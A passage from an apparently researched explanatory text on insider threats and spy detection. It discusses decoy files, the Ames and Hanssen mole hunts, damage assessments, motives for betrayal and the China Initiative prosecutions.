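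If the hospital in the earlier example added a false patient record to its database, an alarm on copying that record would be useless, because the administrator copies every record each night. But if the invented patient had a working email address that began to receive advertisements, the hospital would know that its records had got out.

Rippling, a company that sells personnel software, combined a decoy with a barium meal in 2025. Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025) gives the company's account. Its security team had noticed an employee searching Slack, its internal messaging system, for the name of a competitor, Deel, 23 times a day on average. Rippling then sent Deel's chairman, head of US legal affairs and outside lawyer a letter that mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that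 Deel would find the messages there interesting. Nobody had ever used the channel. Rippling says the employee searched for it within hours.

The employee, Keith O'Brien, later swore in an affidavit that Deel had paid him to spy (Morse, *The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets*, 2025). Deel denies wrongdoing. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a US criminal investigation into the affair, and Deel said it was not aware of one (PYMNTS, *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling*, 2026).

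If Rippling's account is right, one search for an empty channel was better evidence than the thousands of searches before it. A curious employee might look up a competitor repeatedly, but would be unlikely to guess the empty channel's name. The search would show that the letter's contents had reached O'Brien, but not which of the three recipients had passed them on or who else had read the letter. Rippling could have narrowed that down by naming a different channel in each letter, though people at the same company might well have compared them.

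Organisations can also use decoys to waste a thief's time. *Feds Look to Fight Leaks with 'Fog of Disinformation'* (2012) describes Fog Computing, a research project that aimed to hide valuable information among worthless data. WE-FORGE, a system from Dartmouth College described in SoS-VO's *Building a Better 'Canary Trap'*, uses AI to write false versions of documents such as drug designs. A thief who picks at random from one real design and 99 false ones has a 1% chance of getting the real one. The decoys would not fool a thief who is one of the chemists working on the drug, because they have to know which version is real.

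### False alarms and missed leaks

Decoys raise fewer false alarms than monitoring software because they don't depend on a definition of normal behavior. A decoy triggers an alert only when somebody accesses it.

Suppose an organisation of 10,000 people, ten of them hostile, plants 500 decoy files. Each file has a 2% chance of attracting a loyal employee during the year, and three of the ten hostile insiders open one. The organisation gets about ten false alerts and three real ones. These numbers are invented, as were those in the previous section, where monitoring software produced about 2,500 false alerts a year among the same number of people.

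The low rate of false alarms depends on where the decoys are and what they are called. A file called "executive salaries" will attract plenty of honest people, while one with a dull name may attract nobody. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file, so the alarm has to ignore them, and an administrator who controls a backup program can use it to open decoys undetected. AI assistants that search everything an employee can open will cause the same problem.

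Seven of the ten hostile insiders in this example never touched a decoy. A spy who sells only the documents he receives in his job has no need to search for others. Marked documents also miss such spies, because a hostile intelligence service doesn't publish what it buys. To learn which version it received, investigators need a source inside that service or a way to read its messages, as the British had with German intelligence during the war.

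A suspect may also recognise the test. Someone with Laatsch's job might know where the decoys are. An insider who spots a marked memo or a decoy can shift suspicion to a colleague by leaking the colleague's copy of the memo or sending them a link to the decoy. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and it is weaker evidence against people who have angered someone with access to the system.

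### Entrapment and loyal staff

In the United States, entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge if government officials induced someone to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In 1992 the Supreme Court overturned Keith Jacobson's conviction because investigators had spent 26 months writing to him under false names before he ordered illegal material. In England a judge can halt the prosecution instead.

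Leaving a decoy in a folder is not entrapment, because it only provides an opportunity. Offering an indebted clerk money for secrets comes much closer. Laatsch would have struggled to argue that the FBI entrapped him, since he had written to a foreign government before the bureau knew of him. The entrapment defence concerns the conduct of officials, so it does not stop a private employer from tempting its staff, although an employment tribunal may still find a dismissal unfair.

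Some police forces test officers' honesty by having someone hand them a wallet full of cash and checking whether all the money reaches the station. Such tests are easier to defend when there is already reason to suspect the person, as Rippling had with its employee. Testing everyone in the organisation of 10,000 would mean deceiving 9,990 loyal people to test the ten who are not.

Loyal people also resent some deceptions more than others. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff a promise of a $650 holiday bonus to test whether they would fall for a fraudulent message. About 500 did, according to The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site. GoDaddy apologised after the story came out. A false invoice would have tested much the same thing without promising anyone money in a bad year.

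An employer can avoid some of the resentment by telling staff that decoys exist without saying where they are. This may even make the decoys work better. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked a network, either with or without decoys. Some testers in each group were warned about deception. Decoys combined with a warning hindered the attackers most. The testers were new to the network, however, and an insider who has worked there for years would have a better idea of which files are real.

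## Searching for a spy after secrets have been lost

Marked documents and decoys can catch someone who is still leaking. But an agency often first learns that it has a spy from the arrests of its sources abroad, whom the spy may have named months earlier. Investigators then have to work backwards by listing the lost secrets, finding out who knew each one, and examining the money, travel and contacts of anyone who knew them all.

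### 200 suspects, then 60, then 12

Suppose a hostile service arrests three of an agency's sources in one year. The agency's records show that 200 employees knew about the first source. Of those, 60 also knew about the second, and 12 of the 60 knew about the third. If one employee betrayed all three and the records are complete, the spy is among the 12.

The investigators then ask for bank records. Suppose that unexplained cash turns up for 60% of paid spies and 5% of loyal employees, so that finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 12. For one of the 12 suspects, the odds become

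$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05} = \frac{12}{11}$$

or a probability of about 52%. Among the original 200 the same cash would raise the probability to only about 6%, so most of the strength of the case comes from the list.

Lists of who had access to a lost secret are drawn from records, which miss people who overheard a conversation or read a file without authorization. Suppose investigators rule out anyone missing from any list, and each list has an independent 90% chance of including the spy. He remains a suspect 73% of the time after three lists, but only 35% of the time after ten. When many secrets have been lost, it is therefore safer to rank people by how many of the losses they could have caused than to rule out anyone missing from one list.

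Two spies can defeat the method completely. Perhaps a former employee betrayed the first source, and a serving officer who had never heard of that source betrayed the other two. The serving officer is then not even among the 200, and all 12 suspects are innocent. But there is still a 46% chance that at least one of them has unexplained cash:

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

A search for a spy will still produce a best suspect even if the leak was technical, such as a hidden microphone or a broken code, or if the sources gave themselves away.

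### Aldrich Ames

In 1985 Aldrich Ames was the CIA officer responsible for checking whether operations involving Soviet sources were genuine and secure. He had debts from a divorce and was about to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian with expensive tastes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how he became a spy. The CIA had authorised him to cultivate Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, which gave him an excuse to enter the Soviet embassy. On 16 April he left a letter there asking for $50,000. In return he named two or three Soviet volunteers who the CIA already believed were under KGB control. He says he intended to swindle the KGB only once.

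The KGB paid Ames in May. On 13 June, without being asked, he gave Chuvakhin documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried the papers out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing the CIA no longer searched what its staff took home. He wanted to get rid of the people best placed to hear about him and warn the Americans.

The arrests came so quickly that by the end of 1985 the Soviet division knew it had a serious problem. Investigators spent much of the next six years pursuing explanations that did not involve Ames.

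| Explanation | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Lee Howard, the dismissed trainee who fled to Moscow | From August 1985 | A real spy, but he could explain fewer than half of more than 20 losses |
| The KGB was reading CIA messages | Late 1985 | Test messages drew no visible reaction |
| Each source or his handlers had made mistakes | Early 1986 | A senior official found problems in every case |
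| A Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy | Early 1987 | The witness withdrew the story |
| Another officer in the Soviet division was living beyond his or her salary | 1988–89 | The money was a spouse's inheritance |
| A defector described a spy recruited in the 1970s | From August 1990 | Investigators judged the lead unreliable after more than a year |
| A CIA officer abroad reported a Soviet-born mole | October 1991 | The officer had probably invented the report |

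Several of these were reasonable to check, and the KGB encouraged some of them through GTPROLOGUE and other deceptions. The third was the weakest. Most long espionage operations contain mistakes, so finding some in every lost case means little unless the surviving cases had fewer. In October 1986 the CIA set up a four-person task force, which included two retired officers brought back for the job. It never fully compared the lost cases with those that survived, or drew up a formal list of suspects.

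According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), only about 40 CIA employees, including Ames, had access to the whole range of sources lost in 1985 and 1986, so a list of suspects would have been manageable. The records that would incriminate Ames were already available in 1987 and 1988.

Nobody asked for the records of Ames's large cash transactions until a colleague became suspicious. Ames returned from a posting in Rome in 1989 and bought a house in Arlington for $540,000 in cash. That November a CIA employee who knew the couple told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means, that he had known about the lost sources, and that his wife's family was not rich. By January 1990 the Treasury had reported three large cash transactions, including deposits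 of $13,000 and $15,000 in 1985 and 1986. The only investigator on the case then left for a two-month training course, and nobody covered for him. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.

He had also just handled the case of the officer whose suspicious wealth turned out to be an inheritance, which may have made it easier for him to believe that Ames's money came from family too. Ames had told colleagues that the money came from his wife's family, and he had a notarised letter ready that described the house as a gift from his mother-in-law. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on little information, that the family was prominent and financially sound.

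Ames also passed two polygraph tests while spying. In 1986 he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but the examiner accepted his explanation that his work made him worry about such approaches. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners, and the examiner stopped the test and told him to come back. He passed four days later with a different examiner. The first examiner noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

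Neither examiner had seen the CIA's background investigation of Ames, which was finished on the day of the first 1991 polygraph session. In that investigation, a colleague had said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The investigators searching for the spy had waited for Ames's routine polygraph so as not to alert him. They kept to the routine, and nobody asked him about his house. After he passed, they became less suspicious and put their inquiry into him on hold that autumn.

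A joint CIA and FBI unit formed earlier in 1991 identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention. Its members admitted that the selection was more art than science, and some of the CIA staff relied on "some kind of vibes" about colleagues they knew. Ames was on everybody's list, although some investigators suspected other people more.

In 1992 the unit finally obtained Ames's bank and credit card records, which showed that he and his wife had been charging as much as $30,000 a month. In August an investigator compared the dates of his deposits with the dates of his meetings with Chuvakhin and found that large cash deposits had usually followed on the next business day. This timing was harder to explain innocently than the amounts, which could have come from a rich mother-in-law. The FBI eventually identified over 14 meetings between May 1985 and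 July 1986, a period of roughly 300 working days. If Ames had deposited innocent money on random days, each deposit would have had about a 5% chance of falling on the day after a meeting, and the chance of three deposits all doing so would have been about 1 in 10,000.

Yet the unit's final report, in March 1993, listed Ames as one of about 40 people with access and did not single him out. The FBI then opened a full investigation. It searched his rubbish and found a torn note about a secret meeting, found messages to the KGB on his home computer, and arrested him on 21 February 1994. He had spent at least $1.4 million between April 1985 and November 1993, while taking home $336,000 in salary. At least ten of the sources he betrayed had been executed.

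The inspectors general disagreed about how well the agencies worked together. The CIA's called the case a model of cooperation, whereas the Justice Department's mainly blamed the CIA for keeping its suspicions about Ames from the FBI before 1991. The praise is most accurate for the final year. Even after matching the deposits to the meetings, nobody in the joint unit suggested that the FBI open a case. The CIA Inspector General was harsher about the financial inquiry and estimated that neglect of that inquiry alone had delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years.

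Ames kept his access to secrets throughout the hunt for the spy. Revoking it might have warned him, but leaving it in place let him keep stealing. In late 1990, when his finances were already in question, the CIA moved him to its Counterintelligence Center, where he could learn about almost every American double agent operation. A search of his office in June 1993 found 144 classified documents, most unrelated to his job. The FBI was watching him by then, but nobody was watching him in 1990, so the CIA took the risk of moving him without gaining any evidence.

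### Angleton and HONETOL

CIA officers were reluctant to suspect a colleague partly because they remembered an earlier search. James Angleton ran the agency's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected and warned that the KGB had a spy in the CIA. Golitsyn said the spy was code-named Sasha, had served in Germany, and had a Slavic background and a surname beginning with K.

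Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had lost a leg in the Second World War, had served in Germany and came from a family once named Klibanski. The FBI investigated him and found no proof, but the CIA forced him out in 1963. In November 1964 the two agencies began a joint search, code-named HONETOL. The FBI withdrew after some months, and Angleton's staff carried on for years. Published counts vary with the period they cover, but are usually about 40 officers suspected and 14 investigated closely. None of the 14 turned out to be a spy. If each of 40 innocent people has a 5% chance of looking guilty, the chance that at least one of them will look guilty is 87%.

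The most likely Sasha was Igor Orlov, a Russian whom the CIA had employed as a source in Germany but never as a staff officer. He later ran a picture-framing shop in Virginia. Orlov denied being Sasha, and prosecutors never charged him.

The search damaged the careers of innocent officers. Paul Garbler, the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, was posted to Trinidad, and Richard Kovich, another officer whose surname began with K, stopped getting promotions. Neither knew why for years. In 1980 Congress allowed the agency to compensate officers harmed by false suspicion, and Karlow, Garbler and Kovich all received money. Suspicion also spread to allies. In 1965, after a warning from Angleton, Norway arrested Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary in its intelligence service. She was innocent, and the real spy, Gunvor Haavik, kept working in the foreign ministry until 1977.

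The same distrust hurt operations against the Soviet Union. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer working abroad under a false identity, had offered his services to the CIA. Angleton's staff decided he was a fake and had his identity revealed to South Africa, which arrested him in 1967. Two years later he went back to the KGB in a prisoner exchange.

Angleton's defenders have a case. Some of Golitsyn's early leads helped expose real spies, including Georges Pâques, a French official at NATO. The KGB had already placed people high in the British and West German services, so it was reasonable to think it had tried the same with the CIA. Defenders also point out that nobody has found a KGB mole among the CIA's career officers of Angleton's time, and that Howard and Ames began spying after he left.

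This last argument is the weakest. Karl Koecher, a Czech spy, became a CIA translator in 1973, when Angleton was still in charge. An agency that recruits few Russians has fewer for a mole to betray, so an absence of disasters does not show that the search was working. Angleton's reasoning could also incriminate anyone. Clare Petty, who had worked on the search, eventually applied it to Angleton and concluded that he was probably the mole.

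After Angleton's departure, the CIA became too slow to suspect both its own officers and its sources. In 1986 a presidential advisory board examined the Howard case and found that officers in the Soviet division had been unable "to think the unthinkable", that one of their own could be a spy. CIA director William Casey told the head of operations that he was appalled, but this had little effect on the search for the cause of the 1985 losses. The CIA Inspector General wrote that counterintelligence had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton's excesses, but also that people used the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse to play down the importance of counterintelligence.

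### Robert Hanssen and the wrong man

In one investigation, the FBI was too reluctant to suspect its own staff and far too sure that a man at the CIA was the spy.

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he spied in three periods, the last ending with his arrest in 2001. While working on a criminal squad in New York, he had spent hours in a file room reading about Soviet espionage cases unrelated to his job, so an official access list would not have included him.

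In October 1985 Robert Hanssen gave the KGB the names of the FBI's two best sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. When the FBI learned of their arrests, a task force tried to list the employees who had known about the two sources. As many as 250 people in the Washington field office alone probably had. The task force gave up on the list and investigated no FBI employee. In September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the bureau, though it had done little to look for one.

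Hanssen was not especially careful. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, but the supervisor did nothing. In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian officer in a garage, told him he worked for the FBI and offered him secrets. The Russians took this for an official provocation and protested. The FBI investigated without identifying him, while he followed the case on the bureau's computers.

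Later, he searched the FBI's case database for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. He ran thousands of searches for secrets he had no reason to see. The system could record these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation against someone. Few innocent people would search for the exact places where Russian spies collect packages, so one review could have given investigators a better lead than years of comparing access lists.

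After Ames's arrest, the agencies still had losses that his spying could not explain. In 1989, for example, somebody had warned Felix Bloch, a State Department official, that he was under investigation. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* tells how this led the FBI to suspect Brian Kelley, the CIA officer who had broken the Bloch case. By Kelley's account, only about seven people at the CIA knew of the investigation, and the FBI eliminated all the others. It may have been right to rule them out, but the FBI had been investigating Bloch too, and its list left out its own employees, including Hanssen, who had betrayed the case.

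The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his telephones and gave him a polygraph under a pretext. He passed, and his lawyer says investigators concluded that he must be a master spy who could beat the machine. They then sent a man posing as a Russian officer to his door to offer him help escaping. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and again they took this as a sign of his skill. A loyal officer would probably also have passed the test and reported the visit. As with Nosenko, nothing he did could have cleared him. Investigators also found his jogging map of a local park and took the marked routes for places where he left documents.

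In August 1999 they confronted him, and the CIA suspended him with pay for about 18 months. Eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth, according to CBS News. Several senior FBI managers also had doubts, but the 70-page report the bureau sent to the Justice Department did not reflect them.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the information had pointed to the CIA and that the FBI could not examine every employee's finances. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General agreed that the suspect had been an understandable first choice, given what the FBI knew then, but criticised the bureau for failing to reconsider. Szady's point about finances is fair for the whole bureau but weaker for the much smaller number of people who knew about Bloch, Motorin and Martynov, although the FBI's records were too poor for it to have named them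 all. Earl Pitts, an FBI employee caught spying in 1996, had also suggested that the bureau look at Hanssen.

The search ended because the FBI bought the KGB's file on its spy. The FBI had offered large sums for information that would convict Kelley, and in 2000 a former Russian intelligence officer sold it the file for $7 million. The file did not contain Hanssen's name because he had never told it to the KGB, a historian explained in an interview on LAist. It did include a tape of the spy talking to a KGB officer in 1986 and a piece of a plastic bag he had used. The investigators expected to hear Kelley's voice on the tape, but one of them recognised Hanssen's. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that two fingerprints on the bag also matched Hanssen's.

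The FBI lured Hanssen back to headquarters with a senior post, watched him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians. The FBI later exonerated Kelley, who returned to the CIA to teach other officers about the case and retired in 2007 with a medal, according to Earley.

Hanssen said that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than anything else. A convicted spy's word is weak evidence on its own, but it fits how openly he banked the money. GCN (2007) reported that inspectors found the FBI had improved its system security, though some of the work was still incomplete.

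### When the spy joins the investigation

The people best qualified to search for a mole may include the mole. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy, became head of the British Secret Intelligence Service's anti-Soviet section in 1944. The next year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to name Soviet spies in Britain, including one who he said ran a counterintelligence department in London. Philby's chief gave him the case. Philby warned Moscow and took about three weeks to reach Istanbul. By then the Soviets had taken Volkov home, where they executed him.

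Philby moved to Washington in 1949, where he became a friend of Angleton's and learned through his post of another search. American codebreakers had found references to a Soviet spy codenamed Homer in wartime telegrams. Investigators had a long list of suspects at the British embassy until a telegram showed that Homer had travelled to New York to see his pregnant wife, which matched the diplomat Donald Maclean. Philby arranged for Maclean to be warned, and in May 1951 Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, who had been living in Philby's house. Burgess's flight brought suspicion on Philby and ended his career in the service, but Philby did not escape to Moscow until 1963.

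Ames and Hanssen both had opportunities to learn about or influence searches for spies. In 1985 the CIA chose Ames to question Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB defector who exposed Howard, and Ames told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. After his posting in Rome, Ames offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of betrayal. Hanssen gave the KGB an FBI study of possible Soviet spies in American agencies. In 1999 he found the Kelley investigation on his computer and told the Russians about it so that they could protect Kelley, who was not working for them.

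The same problem has appeared in a private company. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The components exploited zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Press accounts of the court papers say that when the company learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the inquiry. SecurityWeek reported that he blamed a developer for leaking tools and fired him. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months, according to the Justice Department's February 2026 announcement, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense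 Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

An organisation can reduce this danger by drawing up the access list first and then choosing investigators who are not on it. Managers in the CIA's Soviet division later said they had kept their distance from the search for Ames because they were suspects themselves. The CIA Inspector General accepted that they should not interfere, but thought a senior colleague not on the list could have taken charge. Outsiders know less about the operations and will work more slowly at first. A small company may have nobody suitable on its staff. Williams's employer would have done better to hire someone from outside.

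### Working out the damage

Once investigators have found the spy, the agency needs to establish what he exposed, altered or caused others to believe. It uses this damage assessment to decide which sources to bring to safety, which codes and plans to replace, and which old reports to withdraw. Assessors start with everything the spy could have reached, because they can't rely on his memory or his honesty. They compare that with records of what he actually took, with his own account, and with what the other side did afterwards.

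Prosecutors often offer a spy a plea agreement partly to learn what secrets were lost. Ames and Hanssen both agreed to talk. Ames admitted telling the Soviets about more than 100 cases and said he could not remember which of several hundred others he had passed on. An agency with people still at risk has to assume he passed on all of them. A spy may also lie to look better. Hanssen said he stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General pointed out that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and that a new search for moles, which he knew about, had just begun.

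Poor records make the search harder and the damage assessment larger. If nobody knows which files an employee opened, assessors have to treat every file he could have opened as lost. They also have to examine what the agency believed because of the spy. Ames had told the KGB which of its own operatives the CIA trusted, so assessors had to review every report from a Soviet source after 1985, including those the CIA had sent to its readers without a proper warning.

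The assessment is different for stolen tools. *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that L3Harris put its losses from Williams's thefts at $35 million, and that the US Treasury said Operation Zero had resold his tools to at least one unauthorised user. The $35 million covers the company's losses, not the harm to people whose phones or computers the buyers broke into, who may never find out. Unlike the killing of a source, the flaws can be repaired if someone tells the software makers, but the repairs also make the tools useless to the governments that paid for them.

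The first explanation for a loss may be wrong or incomplete. The CIA initially blamed Howard for the exposure of a source whom Ames had also named. Ames gave the KGB the names of Motorin and Martynov in June 1985, and Hanssen confirmed them that October. An assessor who attributed both losses to Ames alone would have missed a clue to Hanssen. Each arrest is therefore a reason to re-examine losses that seemed settled and ask whether the newly discovered spy explains them better, or whether two people gave away the same secret.

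The known spies still don't clearly account for every loss. In May 1985, weeks before Ames handed over his list, the Soviets suddenly recalled one of the CIA's sources. Howard may have been responsible, since he is thought to have met the KGB in January and again that May. Some former CIA officers believe other losses from that year point to an uncaught spy. They may be right, but incomplete access lists, careless sources and undiscovered microphones would also leave a few cases unexplained.

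## Grievance, loyalty and the harm done by suspicion

A damage assessment establishes what a spy gave away. To prevent the next case, an employer also needs to know why people start spying. Most known spies joined in good faith, so something in their lives or at work must have changed afterwards. But an employer who looks for such changes too aggressively can drive out loyal people, or teach them to keep quiet.

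### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence officers traditionally attribute betrayal to money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). The list is a memory aid for recruiters deciding what to offer a target. It comes from officers' experience and from what spies said after their arrest, not from any comparison of spies with loyal colleagues.

Each motive has its textbook case. Aldrich Ames wanted money, and Walter Kendall Myers believed in the Cuban revolution. In the mid-1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men and blackmailed him into spying. Sex between men was then a crime in Britain. Ego covers both the wish to feel important and the wish to get even. Earl Pitts of the FBI offered to spy for the KGB in 1987 because he resented being posted to New York on a salary he could hardly live on.

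Few spies have only one motive. Vassall also took Soviet money and lived well on it, and so did Pitts. Randy Burkett argued in the CIA's journal in 2013 that MICE is too crude even for recruiters, who would do better to study how people come to like, trust and feel obliged to one another. Money also explains fewer cases than it used to, since most of the more recent American spies received none.

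In the 1980s American agencies interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies for a study called Project Slammer. Many thought of themselves as special, felt unappreciated by their employers and did not believe they were bad people. These accounts may be self-serving, since the prisoners had had years to justify what they did. Many loyal employees also need money, hold strong opinions or feel unappreciated, so motives alone can't explain why so few of them spy.

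### The critical path

In their 2015 article *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers try to explain how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. The employee arrives with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or friends in a hostile group. Stress at home, at work or over money makes these worse. The employee then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores the behaviour or responds badly. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, but a good response at any stage can stop the progression.

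The evidence comes from case files and studies of offenders. In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 78% of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had done so before they handed over secrets. About 80% of offenders in a study involving computer systems had already come to their employers' attention for lateness, arguments or security violations.

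Shaw and Sellers give no comparable figures for loyal staff, and neither do the studies of spies' debts and drug use. Most employees probably have at least one bad event at work over several years. Researchers who already know how a case ended can also find significance in almost anything. For example, the article's account of Ana Montes's travel includes summers with her family in Puerto Rico, which is a US territory.

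Suppose that each of the four factors is three times as common among hostile insiders as among loyal ones, and that the factors occur independently. If one employee in a thousand is hostile, the odds for somebody who shows all four are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 3^4 = \frac{81}{999} \approx \frac{1}{12.3}$$

That person is still more than 92% likely to be loyal. The real chance of disloyalty is probably lower than this figure implies, because the factors are not independent. Someone who drinks heavily is also more likely to arrive late, quarrel with colleagues and get a bad review.

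Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", but they suggest that investigators might assign points to each factor and compare the total with known cases. This would be risky, because a score looks more exact than the evidence behind it. The path is better used to decide whom to help than whom to accuse, since a loyal employee with a drinking problem also benefits from help.

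Employers also make mistakes. After Chelsea Manning had a violent episode and was demoted, the army took away her weapon but not her access to classified files. Dismissal is another dangerous moment. In one study of critical infrastructure systems, former employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage. One company fired its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Years later he hacked the company, and he blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him. That is a convenient excuse, but the company could easily have treated him politely.

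### Positive deterrence

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied whether treating staff better reduces insider incidents, an approach they call positive deterrence. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* defines it as workforce practices that make employees want to protect the organisation, including fair pay, flexible hours, help with personal problems and considerate supervisors. It is meant to complement access limits and monitoring, which the article still describes as essential.

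The main data come from *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016). The researchers first examined three incidents involving disgruntled insiders and rated each person from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection to co-workers and belief that the organisation supported its staff. Only the rating for organisational support was negative in all three cases. Two of the insiders stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues while betraying their employer.

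The researchers then surveyed members of a group of insider threat professionals in August 2016 and got usable answers from 23 organisations. One person at each estimated how often employees stole data or sabotaged systems, and how well supported and fairly treated employees generally felt. On five-point scales, each additional point of support was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and each additional point of fairness with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78).

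Both results are statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that support prevents betrayal. The same person supplied both estimates, so a respondent who disliked the employer might have rated it badly on everything. Only about five of the 23 answered every question, and the researchers used statistical methods to fill in the missing answers. The misbehaviour may also have come first, since an organisation with many thefts may impose harsh controls that make its staff feel unsupported. Moore and colleagues say that they cannot generalise from their sample to other organisations and have not shown cause and effect.

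They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees, around 150 of them disgruntled. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attacked, which produced about six incidents in 20 years. When employees became disgruntled at half the previous rate and recovered 50% faster, incidents fell by half. This result follows largely from the assumption that only disgruntled employees attack. Better management would have done little to stop Myers, who spied out of conviction, or a North Korean programmer who took the job under a stolen name.

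A later survey of the same professional group found significant concern that heavy controls damage trust, productivity and the retention of good staff. The case for positive deterrence therefore doesn't depend entirely on catching or preventing spies. Martin and Mercer argue that trust benefits an organisation well beyond any reduction in insider risk.

### A safe way out

Support comes too late for someone who has already started spying. David Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed the convicted spies Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, believes that people become spies when they can no longer bear a private sense of failure. After the initial relief, he says, many regret it but feel trapped, because the hostile service can expose them and confessing means prison.

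In 2014 Charney proposed a new government body, the National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, to give spies a way to stop. Those who came forward would avoid prison, but they would lose their access, repay the money they had received for spying, accept further financial penalties and tell investigators everything. The government would learn of its losses years earlier, and hostile services would have to wonder which of their spies had confessed.

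One objection is that a guaranteed exit makes spying less frightening to start. Suppose a fifth of spies took the offer, on average halfway through their spying careers. Total years of spying would fall by 10%, but an 11% rise in the number of people who started would cancel the gain. Nobody knows how large either effect would be. Years of spying are also a poor measure of harm, since Ames betrayed more than ten sources within two months of first approaching the Soviets.

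Many colleagues would also think it unjust to spare someone like Ames prison, since the Soviets executed some of the people he betrayed. A hostile service could send someone with a false or partial confession to mislead the damage assessment, much as it sends dangles. Charney's theory is also based on three men, all of whom investigators had caught.

Still, the idea addresses a gap. Hanssen stopped spying twice and resumed both times, so an offer might have appealed to him in the years between. It makes most sense for people at an early stage, such as the coerced employee who has copied one file and wants to stop. A limited version could promise lenient treatment for a prompt confession and exclude anyone whose spying had led to deaths.

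### The China Initiative

Employers can also do harm by suspecting the wrong people, as the CIA's search for a mole in the 1960s and the FBI's pursuit of Brian Kelley showed. Suspicion based on national origin can affect thousands of people who have given no cause for it. Shaw and Sellers count immigration from places associated with an adversary, or family visits there, as possible risk indicators.

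The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft committed for the Chinese government. It also prosecuted university scientists, usually for hiding Chinese jobs or funding rather than for spying, and the outcomes of the best-known cases varied widely.

| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine technology | Convicted in 2021; 20 years in prison |
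| Hongjin Tan, scientist at a petroleum company | Stealing trade secrets about batteries | Guilty plea in 2019; two years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about Chinese funding, and tax offences | Convicted in 2021; home confinement and a fine |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding links to a Chinese university | Hung jury, then acquittal by the judge in 2021 |
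| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese links in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | Convicted on four counts in 2022; judges later overturned all four |

In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. The conviction rate understates the programme's success, because many defendants were in China and unlikely ever to stand trial. But the academic cases fared badly because an undisclosed post is weak evidence of spying when universities have encouraged staff to work with China and the forms are unclear. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen after the Energy Department told them its form had not required the disclosures.

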